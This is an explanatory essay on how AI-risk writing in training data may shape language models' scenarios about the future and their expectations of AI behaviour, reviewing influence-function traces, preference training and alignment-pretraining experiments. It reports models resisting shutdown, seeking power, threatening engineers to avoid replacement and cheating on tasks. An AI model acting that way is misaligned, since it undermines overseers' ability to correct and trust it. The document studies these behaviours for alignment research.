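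Whether GPT-4's answers were narrower than the news depends on the measure. Allaham and Diakopoulos used the Gini coefficient, which is higher when a few categories take most of the total, and got 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for the news. By the effective number of categories, calculated as it was for causes in Kauk's results, the news is narrower, with 4.3 against GPT-4's 4.9, because societal impacts alone account for 42% of the news harms. The missing categories are therefore better evidence of a blind spot than the overall spread is.

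The effective number for Kauk's models was 1.3, far below 4.9, but Kauk offered four options and asked every model the same question, while Allaham and Diakopoulos used ten categories and 514 different descriptions. A description of a facial recognition system, for example, strongly suggests a privacy harm, so much of the variety in GPT-4's answers must have come from the requests.

The results also give a rough upper limit on how often GPT-4 mentioned human extinction. Allaham and Diakopoulos placed existential threats under "physical and digital harms", along with wrongful convictions and abusive chatbots. That category contained 40 of GPT-4's answers, less than 8% of the total, and it is very unlikely that all 40 were about extinction.

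### What people write about chatbots

People who get a description of a product also tend to write about that product. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) collected 106 short stories by people in the United States about the future impact of personal chatbots. Before writing, participants read about what chatbots can and cannot do and saw a screenshot of ChatGPT. The researchers checked for stories written by a model, and 14 people withdrew when confronted with the result.

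About half of the stories, 51, were set in everyday private life, and another 21 in business. The writers worried about lost skills and creativity, isolation, unemployment, misinformation, privacy and the power of large technology companies. Kieslich and colleagues do not report AI takeover as a theme. Some characters lose control, but in the sense that they come to depend on a chatbot and drift away from other people.

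This doesn't show that people rarely think about AI takeover, because a story about a personal chatbot leaves little room for one, as does a description of a facial recognition system. A fair comparison would give people and models the same instructions, but Kieslich and colleagues did not test models.

The human stories do differ from the model-written futures in who benefits. Benefits for individuals appeared in 47 of the human stories and harms to individuals in 40, but benefits for society appeared in only 5 and harms to society in 26. The models in Lantta's thesis mostly wrote hopeful futures for the whole world. Lantta also cites surveys of young adults in Finland and the United States, who were often positive about their own lives but very pessimistic about the world. If these patterns hold more widely, a model's default future is more optimistic than the one many people would write,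 at least when the request doesn't mention catastrophe.

### When models discuss the future with each other

In a conversation, each answer becomes part of the next request. Sarah Pink, an anthropologist at Monash University in Australia who studies possible futures, supplied a question for a discussion between Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. She asked what AI could do to help researchers learn about people's lives in 2050, and which methods it would choose.

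Pink (2025), in *Response to the LLM discussion on Investigating Possible Futures*, calls the result "inherently optimistic". The models treated even entrenched conflicts as problems to solve, often returned to sustainability and kept saying that humans should make the decisions. Grok did mention a danger, that an AI might appear to take sides by how it frames solutions. This concern is about fairness, and the AI is still a helper, as it was in Pink's question. Pink comments only on selected themes, so an AI takeover could have come up elsewhere in the discussion.

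Her account also shows how an idea can spread once one model introduces it. DeepSeek proposed "gamified proxy voting", in which people express their priorities through games at festivals. Grok adopted the proposal by name and added simulations in which people "play" the year 2050, and Gemini suggested games for people without technical skills. Pink found this enthusiasm for games worrying. A mention of superintelligence early in a long conversation could spread the same way, whether it came from the user or a model.

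To Pink, the models' writing seemed like the work of computer scientists, with few traces of social science, and she wondered whether the models resemble their makers. If they do, their writing reflects a profession much larger than the small community behind the canon.

### Would "superintelligence" bring in the canon?

A cue word is a word in a request that is strongly associated with one body of writing. For the canon, the obvious example is "superintelligence", the title of Bostrom's book. A direct test would send a model the same request many times with the word and many times without it. None of the studies described above did this, so any estimate of the word's effect must be inferred from the effects of other words.

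A small word in the prompt can have large effects, including some that a user wouldn't expect from its meaning. Rettberg and Wigers put "potential" in their prompt because, in early tests without it, the model often summarised existing novels. When they later left it out, the model usually wrote in the language of the country instead of English.

Other words that look like strong cues have very little effect. Lantta describes an experiment by Sarah Cooney, who asked ChatGPT to imagine a different world. One of her prompts named Pope Francis and used the word "encyclical" (a papal letter), but the answer contained no religion or spirituality. Evidently, a model can respond to the topic of a request and ignore the tradition its words come from. A request that uses the word "superintelligence" might therefore get an optimistic list of medical breakthroughs, without the AI-risk ideas associated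 with the word.

That seems less likely when the request also mentions danger, as Kauk's question about extinction did. But Kauk also used a fixed list of options and much newer models than Lantta did, so the wording can't fully explain the difference between the two results.

The available samples are also too small to rule out that canon ideas appear occasionally. Lantta had 36 texts for each adjective, and an idea that appears in 5% of a model's answers has about a 16% chance of being absent from 36 independent ones. Lantta's "very few" is the closest any of these studies comes to counting canon ideas in freely written futures. None of them reports how many texts contained an intelligence explosion or a treacherous turn, and all of them used models from 2025 or earlier.

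Anyone who makes such a count will have to separate what the user asked for from what the model added. Suppose the request is "Describe a future with superintelligence in 2050". A superintelligent machine in the answer should not be counted, because the user asked for one. The request leaves open whether there is one such machine or thousands, who owns them and whether they have goals of their own. If the model writes about a single system that hides its goal until nobody can stop it, the model has added the number, the goal and the deception.

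## How do these ideas get from training text into a scenario?

When a request doesn't specify what a superintelligent machine does, a language model fills in the details using patterns from its training. The AI-risk canon is a tiny part of the training text, but it can make up most of the text on a narrow subject. If a model is somewhat more likely to produce one storyline than others, post-training can make that storyline the answer nearly every user gets. Researchers have studied parts of this process and, in a few cases, have traced an answer back to particular documents, but none has yet traced an idea all the way from the canon to a freely written scenario.

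### A small share of the text, a large share of the subject

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training text has a million documents, and 1,000 of them belong to the canon. The word "superintelligent" appears in 400 of those 1,000 and in 100 of the other 999,000. The canon is then 0.1% of the text, but among documents that contain the word its share is

400 / (400 + 100) = 80%

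A model predicts the next words from the words so far, so training text that resembles the request affects the output much more than the training text as a whole. A sentence that begins "The superintelligent system decided to" resembles those 500 documents, four out of five of which come from the canon.

The result depends heavily on how rarely the word appears outside the canon. If it appeared in another 1,600 newspaper articles and company announcements, the canon's share would fall to 400 out of 2,100 documents, or 19%. A cue word can therefore become a much weaker sign of the canon as it spreads into ordinary language.

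To train a model on text with very little about AI in it, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built a blocklist for general discussion of AI and for sinister fictional machines such as Hal 9000. It flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. The list probably catches many pages that mention AI only in passing, so the share of text really about AI should be lower, and the canon's share lower still. In the invented collection, 9.30% would be 93,000 documents, and the canon's 1,000 would be about 1% of them. The canon would therefore be a small minority of the text relevant to a request that mentions AI but nothing more specific. This is consistent with how rarely superintelligent machines appear in the futures that Lantta collected.

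The calculation leaves a lot out. Long documents count for more than short ones, developers remove duplicates and favour some sources over others, and a network doesn't look up documents when it writes. Other words in the request matter too. "Write a bedtime story about a superintelligent teapot" contains the cue word, but most of the text it resembles was written for children.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

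The most direct evidence about the canon concerns models that are now long out of date. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues estimated which training passages had made particular answers more likely. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was far smaller than the leading models even then.

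The obvious way to find out whether a passage mattered is to train the model again with an extra copy of it and compare the answers. Doing this for every passage would cost far too much. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model instead:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, z is the training passage, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the passage. ∇, the gradient, is how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss over all the training data curves around the final parameters. The more sharply the loss curves in some direction, the less one extra passage can move the parameters that way.

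Suppose a model has only one parameter, that raising it slightly increases f at a rate of 2 and reduces the loss on the passage at a rate of 3, and that the curvature is 4. The influence is −2 × (1/4) × (−3) = 1.5, which is positive, so an extra copy of the passage should make the answer more likely. The estimated change is the influence divided by the number of training passages. This is tiny for a large collection, so the scores are mostly useful for ranking passages. With 52 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have more than 10²¹ entries, so Grosse and colleagues had to approximate it.

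Three of the traced answers came from an early version of Anthropic's assistant, which sometimes played the part of a dangerous AI. The table compares the top-ranked passages for a small model, with 810 million parameters, and for the largest one.

| Query | Request | Answer | Small model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paperclips" | A good plan for making many paperclips, thinking "like a superintelligent goal-directed agent" | Acquire resources, defend the factory against shutdown, continue until resources run out | Mostly unrelated text with matching words, such as "paper" repeated over and over | Almost entirely articles on catastrophic AI risk, many of them about the paperclip maximizer |
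| "Superintelligent" | "What are your goals?" | Become superintelligent, gain resources and power, defend itself against humans | Mostly unrelated text with matching words, such as a page about Minecraft servers | Almost entirely articles on catastrophic AI risk |
| "Shutdown" | Does the assistant consent to being shut down? | No, because it enjoys living and learning | Unrelated text with matching words, such as "continue existing" | Largely science fiction about lifelike AIs |

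One of the passages behind the paperclips answer discusses an AI that might hide its true capabilities until it was protected against human intervention. This idea is known as the treacherous turn, though the passage doesn't use the term. In a passage behind the "superintelligent" answer, a robot disables its own off switch because it has to fetch coffee. Omohundro made the same argument about a chess-playing robot.

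The top passage for "shutdown" is a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's *2010* in which the computer Hal asks why the crew has to leave. Another highly ranked passage, about a man dying of thirst in the desert who meets a snake, contains no AI. The large model's refusal to be shut down therefore drew partly on stories about human survival. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* reports that the same English passages still had influence when the researchers translated this exchange into Korean and Turkish, and that the effect was much stronger in larger models. This suggests that larger models connect texts by meaning as well as by wording.

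The paperclips result is less surprising given that the user told the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent and mentioned paperclips, the canon's best-known object. It shows where an answer comes from once the user has supplied the cue. The "superintelligent" result is stronger evidence, since the user asked only about goals and the assistant introduced the other ideas. An influence score helps to explain an existing answer, but it can't show how often the assistant would have given a more ordinary one, and Grosse and colleagues picked these examples because the assistant had role-played a misaligned AI.

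The researchers found no near-identical sentences in the training text. The influence was spread over many passages, each accounting for no more than a small part of an answer. They concluded that the assistant was imitating at a fairly abstract level, which fits borrowed storylines and assumptions better than quotation. They took the results as weak evidence against a rival explanation, that the model had planned its way to these answers. They could not rule it out, because a general planning skill might come from so many passages that none would rank among the most influential.

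Grosse and colleagues tested how the order of words in a passage affects its influence on a model's answers, using invented facts such as that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Passages that mentioned the office before the name had much more influence on the answer "Zorald Pfaff" than passages that named him first. If storylines work in a similar way, an article that introduces a superintelligent machine and then describes its actions would be well suited to influencing answers to requests that begin with such a machine.

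Grosse and colleagues listed several limits. They could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, so they probably missed some of the most influential passages, and they looked at only one type of layer in the network. The answers came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed the influence scores for pretrained models, so the scores leave out any contribution from post-training. Other researchers had found that influence functions for neural networks are a poor match for the results of retraining the model.

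### How far can the traces be trusted?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether the passages an influence function ranks highest contain what they are supposed to have taught the model. They removed every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the world, from a body of text, then trained one model on the full text and another on what was left. If only the first model learned the property, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, and a good influence function should rank those sentences highly.

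On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property itself. The models were small by current standards, trained on at most 5.6 billion word fragments, and the tests were about grammar and facts, not plots. Still, the result weakens the inference from the 2023 traces, because an article on AI risk might rank highly for sharing a topic with the answer even if the plot came from elsewhere.

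Earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues review suggests the same thing. Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked at the 500 documents that most influenced each of a model's factual answers, and found documents supporting the answer in only 30–55% of cases. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training text, and their models still learned the construction from related ones. A model might similarly learn to write a treacherous turn without any text by Bostrom or his readers, if its training text included enough stories about spies and palace coups.

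Other recent work gives more reason to trust the method. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned models on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which also made the models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. One model did so about 45% of the time. The researchers then ranked the examples by influence score and retrained without some of them. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth barely changed it. The scores therefore predicted the effect of retraining, at least for a small fine-tuning set. But the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes, so a trace made on one model in 2023 may not hold for a model from 2026.

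Developers sometimes name a source without publishing a trace of this kind. In tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told it could be replaced. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic believed the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description fits the canon and killer-robot films equally well, so even if Anthropic is right, we can't tell from it how much either contributed.

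### How preference training sharpens a default

Preference training, a part of post-training, can narrow the range of answers a model gives. People mark the better of two answers, and developers then train the model to produce answers that would win such comparisons. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its pretrained version.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this narrows a model's answers because people prefer text that feels familiar. They write the reward for giving answer y to request x as

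r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the pretrained model gives it, α is the strength of the preference for familiar text, and ε is noise. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. Raters still tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities.

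The formula for sharpening follows in two steps. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model under this kind of training gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Putting the reward into that expression turns the familiarity term into another power of π_ref:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, only the first part matters. Each answer's original probability is raised to the power γ, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. Since γ is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, common answers become more common.

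Suppose a pretrained model answers a request with one of three storylines, in 60%, 25% and 15% of cases, and γ is 2. Squaring the shares gives 0.36, 0.0625 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.445. Dividing each square by that total gives new shares of about 81%, 14% and 5%. The effective number of storylines, calculated as for Kauk's causes, falls from 2.2 to 1.5. If γ were 3, the leading storyline's share would be 92%.

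Sharpening increases the share of whichever storyline is already ahead, which may not be the canon's. Suppose the canon's storyline has only one rival. If the wording of the request gives the canon's storyline an 80% share, squaring raises this to 94%. If a different wording gives it 1%, squaring reduces this to about 0.01%. The same training could therefore make canon ideas nearly universal in answers to one request and nearly absent from answers to another. This might be one reason the models in Kauk's test and those in Lantta's thesis behaved so differently, though nobody has measured the shares. The effect also depends on how the remaining share is split among rivals. If a hundred storylines had 1% each, squaring would leave them all at 1%.

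Real preferences could also change the order. Raters may prefer hopeful stories to grim ones, which would show up in r_true. In the three-storyline example, the second storyline would be as likely as the first if its reward were about 1.75β higher. The value of γ is also hard to determine for any actual product. Developers choose β, and the estimate of α comes from ratings on a particular scale, so the two numbers can't simply be combined.

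Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye," and all three examples they print continue with "Elara vanished" and mention a cold side of the bed. When they asked for several stories with the same opening, each with a probability, the model wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song. The model could still write less typical stories, but it almost never did so when given the ordinary request.

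### Other places where variety gets lost

Other causes often reduce variety more than preference training does. Zhang and colleagues followed a 70-billion-parameter model through its training and scored how much its poems differed from one another. The pretrained model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. More than two-thirds of the total drop happened before preference training.

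Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made a similar comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety each training stage removed, averaged over 15 tasks.

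| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The Think version, which reasons in writing before it answers, was trained on the output of just two other models and lost most of its variety at once. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, was then trained on examples from more sources, and regained some of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data largely determines where variety is lost. A third version that skipped the first two stages kept 93% of the variety.

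In creative writing, both Think and Instruct lost 63% of their variety, but a model acting as judge still preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The wording of the Think version's stories became more varied while their meanings converged. A reader of two model-written scenarios could therefore notice the different wording and miss that the plot is the same. The stories were not completely uniform, though, and a separate measure of logical differences between them stayed fairly high.

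Chat assistants receive each request inside a template, with hidden markers that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers make a model's stories and other free-form answers more alike, even when the sampling settings are highly random. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, some models produce more varied output than the people or texts they are meant to match.

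### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found reasons to doubt that a scenario writer can get much variety by using models from several developers. They put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with a maximum of 1. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers from the same model were even more similar, averaging above 0.8 for 79% of requests.

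Some of the overlaps were word for word. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Most models also compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that the similarity scores are easy to misread. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are very low because the answers have nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median score was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. An average of 0.71 between two models could therefore come largely from answering the same question in a similar style.

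Some convergence remained after this correction. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of the answers they re-examined from the earlier study. Sculptors, pickpockets and weavers were much less common. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so models may agree less on other subjects. Neither study included answers from people, who might also compare time to a river.

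Models agree on the river even though it comes from common culture rather than a small community. So when several models produce the same story about AI, their agreement shows that they share sources or training methods, but not which ones. Kauk named shared training data as one possible reason why newer models' estimates of AI risk are closer together.

Models can also get these ideas from other models. The Think version of Olmo 3 learned to answer from the output of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the Instruct version learned partly from the output of OpenAI's GPT models. This kind of training could make one model's default storyline the default in another, even if the second model's developers had removed every article about the paperclip maximizer from its pretraining text.

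## Does changing what models read about AI change how they expect an AI to act?

Influence functions trace a finished model's answer back to the training text behind it. A more direct test is to change the text, retrain the model and compare the results. Tice and colleagues, who built the blocklist for AI-related text, did this with several versions of one small model. The text greatly affected how the models completed short scenes about an AI, especially when it showed AI systems behaving well. The models only had to choose between two endings, so it is less clear whether the text would change a freely written scenario.

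### Turner's hypothesis

The experiment tested self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to create it. A misaligned AI acts against the intentions of the people who build or use it. The best-known statement of the idea is *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, which Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, posted on LessWrong as TurnTrout (2025). Turner argued that a model trained to predict a blog post about powerful AI having bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. According to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, Turner's proposed remedies included filtering out such text and giving more weight to positive examples.

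Turner called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, but was suspicious because the misbehaviour researchers had seen in models closely resembled what safety writers had already described online. Those writers may have predicted correctly, or researchers may have found only what they looked for. The writing may also have helped cause the behaviour.

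Some LessWrong readers objected that a capable AI would work out deception by itself, whatever its developers removed from the training text. TurnTrout replied that a model can learn what deception is without learning that AI systems deceive. Similarly, a model writing a scenario may have learned about the treacherous turn without treating it as the likely next event whenever an AI appears.

### Several versions of one model

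Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text. Another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text followed, in a stage called midtraining. A full run cost about $35,000. There were four main versions:

- One got ordinary text.
- One got text without most discussion of AI, with repeats of the remaining documents to fill the gap.
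- One got ordinary text plus invented documents about misaligned AI.
- One got ordinary text plus invented documents about well-behaved AI.

The invented documents made up about 1% of the text. They included mock research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned action usually brings the AI something useful for almost any goal, such as resources or protection from shutdown, as instrumental convergence would predict. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*, and 1,503 from a textbook. The invented documents covered only the article questions, so the textbook questions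 show whether an effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. It includes two extra versions that got the misaligned-AI documents only near the end of training. The last column gives results after post-training, without a system prompt.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
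|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect of the four main conditions. The effect was much larger than that of removing AI discussion, even though the model trained on these documents had also read all the usual text about dangerous machines. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because their documents often show an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it, whereas a model trained on filtered text has hardly seen an AI face such a decision.

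For each article question, the training data included about 2,800 documents in which an AI made the right choice in a similar situation. The fall from 45% to 9% on those questions is therefore less impressive than the fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. However, the textbook covers many of the same dangers as the articles, and its questions have the same format.

### Results that complicate the story

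Random guessing would select the misaligned action 50% of the time. The 45% for ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that the model expected AI to behave badly, and judging by the score alone, the 51% could be the result of guessing.

The version trained on ordinary text also showed the strongest bias towards one answer position. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so this bias pushes a score towards 50%. It probably explains only a little of the gap between 45% and 31%. If a model picked the first option 60% of the time, around the upper end for most of their prompts, a true rate of 31% would be measured as about 35%.

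Adding documents about misaligned AI throughout training had a modest effect that did not carry over to the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained this way chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But the models trained on the same kind of document only late in training got much worse and stayed worse, although they saw about a tenth as many of these tokens, so timing seems to have mattered more than quantity. Web pages about the canon are presumably scattered through pretraining, so the late additions are a poor guide to their effect.

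The effect of the filter, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, is also hard to interpret. Tice and colleagues wanted it to miss as little as possible, and technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among its most common triggers. It flagged a news report on a Pentagon ethics consultation and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course, in which a guest speculated about war between humans and another intelligent species. The drop from 45% to 31% therefore reflects the removal of text about AI in general, and it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the AI-risk canon. After post-training, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrank from 14 points to 4.

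Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one training run per version, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance between runs.

### From a two-choice question to a scenario

Each question is a very short story about an AI, and the model's answer is what the AI does next. When the prompt tells a pretrained model that it is an AI, the model can only continue the text in a way that fits what it has read about AI. Tice and colleagues call the resulting range of expected behaviour the alignment prior. A model writing a scenario has to make similar decisions throughout the plot, such as whether the system reports a fault in its own code or whether it accepts being replaced. If training text shifts those decisions in a test, it could plausibly shift them in a story too.

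Their results also include a small test of telling the model that it is an AI. After post-training, the version trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 35% of article questions with no system prompt, and in 41% when the system prompt was "You are an AI assistant." On the textbook questions, the same prompt raised the rate from 29% to 39%. The version trained without AI discussion barely changed. The prompt apparently led the first model to draw on something it had learned from text about AI. On the same article questions, however, the rate for Meta's Llama 2 fell from 44% to 30% with the prompt, perhaps because its developers had trained it more thoroughly to play an assistant.

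These tests don't measure what a model writes when nobody supplies the options. The questions include both the dilemma and the misaligned action, so they can't show whether the model would have thought of either. A model that picks the aligned action 91% of the time could still write about a hostile superintelligence whenever someone asks for a dramatic future, because a disaster makes a better plot. Another model might often pick the misaligned action but fill its scenarios with hospital software and job losses. Single-letter answers also leave out most of the details a reader would check for AI-risk community ideas, such as how many AI systems there are, whether one improves itself and how the story ends.

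### Anthropic's stories about good AI

Anthropic has tried something similar on much more capable models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional workplace dilemmas, where an AI could reach its goal or avoid replacement by doing something plainly unethical. They considered whether safety training had rewarded the behaviour by mistake, other training had encouraged it, or safety training had left a gap.

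They concluded that a gap between the safety training and the tests was largely responsible. Most of the training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the tests put the model in charge of tools such as email. They argue that in this unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction.

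Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one of the tests when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. The model seems to have expected worse behavior from other AI characters than from Claude. This matters for scenarios about the future because they are usually about some other AI. A developer could make an assistant very well behaved without much changing how the AIs in its stories act, though Kutasov and colleagues did not test this.

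To change the model's expectations, they trained it on invented stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The stories did not resemble the tests, but about 14 million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour significantly. In a later experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added roughly 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to a larger set of documents about the constitution. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they described the character's reasoning as well as its actions. Adding them cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. With a large, well-constructed set of documents and stories, the rate of misbehaviour in one test fell from 65% to 19%.

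The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that scores well. Kutasov and colleagues did not determine which feature of the stories mattered. They suspect that showing a psychologically healthy character helped, but any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

The stories are good evidence that fiction can change how a model expects an AI to act. They are weaker evidence about where the bad behaviour came from, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user on an ethical dilemma also worked, and three million tokens of these did as well as about 85 million tokens of examples closely modelled on the tests. That doesn't show that a lack of such conversations caused the bad behaviour. To show that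 science fiction was responsible, Anthropic would have had to train a model without it.

### Does later training matter more?

The best-known reply to Turner is AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, published before Tice and colleagues' results. The group also produced *AI 2027*, so it has an obvious stake in the question. The reply argues that pretraining is "a minority influence" on how a model behaves. Its example is Claude, which mostly acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be and hardly ever like the Terminator. Claude also shows an interest in animal welfare, which is more typical of Anthropic than of the internet. The group expected pretraining's relative influence to shrink further as companies spent more on training models to solve hard problems.

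AI Futures Project also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents about its habits. Claude cheated more on a difficult task after reading that it often cheated than after reading that it never did. Further training that addressed its behaviour removed most of the difference. The group thinks a prophecy fulfils itself only if it is very prominent and developers do little afterwards to correct its effect. It adds that one more scenario would be "a drop in the ocean" of training text. If the effect turned out to be serious, developers could filter their data, and they could also use the effect by training models on stories about cooperative AI.

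The two sides are close on this last point. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked Turner to add a disclaimer to his post because he expected people to use the post against anyone who discussed the dangers. Turner added one, telling readers to intervene on AI training and leave human conversations alone.

Later experiments partly support both sides. In the work by Tice and colleagues, post-training removed most of the benefit of filtering, as one would expect from the reply. But after post-training, the version trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action in 13% of cases, against 35% for the ordinary version. A minority influence can evidently be large, at least in a small model whose post-training did not target these dilemmas.

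OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, is less favourable to Turner's hypothesis. OpenAI trained versions of a model similar to its o4-mini on about 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had invented, either about good AI or about bad AI. It then trained the models to reason, without any safety training. On the original questions, the versions still came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the documents about good AI had no consistent advantage over those about bad AI. In the conversation tests, models trained on either set did as well as or better than those given no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment, whether the AI in the documents behaved well or badly, may have made the subject more prominent for the model.

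In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed that a small number of training examples can override such documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, and trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

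However, the model could still recite the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model quoted phrases from the charter in its written reasoning and then chose the cheaper option anyway. This matters for scenarios because they consist entirely of writing. Training can change how a model acts without erasing what it learned from reading, so a model that never resists shutdown might still describe an AI that does. Baines and colleagues did not ask for stories, but their results are a reason not to assume that later training that improves a model's conduct also removes the canon from its fiction.

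The explanation from Kutasov and colleagues is consistent with this. If models fall back on pretraining where later training has gaps, then how they write a fictional AI depends on whether developers ever train them on how one should behave. Developers certainly train models to write pleasing stories, which probably makes their default portrayal of an AI gentler. They have much less reason to correct the motives of a fictional superintelligence that a user has requested.

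### Science fiction or AI-safety writing?

Neither Tice and colleagues nor Anthropic separated the effects of science fiction from those of AI-safety writing. The blocklist used by Tice and colleagues contained 32 fictional machines, such as Skynet, and 29 AI-safety organisations, such as MIRI, along with the names of AI companies and 151 general terms. They removed all of these at once. Their invented documents also mix the two. Some are written as science fiction, but the situations in all of them come from questions based on AI-safety articles and podcasts. A mock film plot among them may therefore contain more AI-safety ideas than a real film does.

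Anthropic's stories were fiction about good AI, so they can't show which writing about bad AI had shaped the model. In public, Anthropic blamed "internet text", but its technical account names science fiction, which is narrower. Ars Technica used the narrower explanation in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) likewise discusses the result in terms of stories, novels and film scripts. Transformer groups science fiction, alignment papers and news coverage as "AI villain data".

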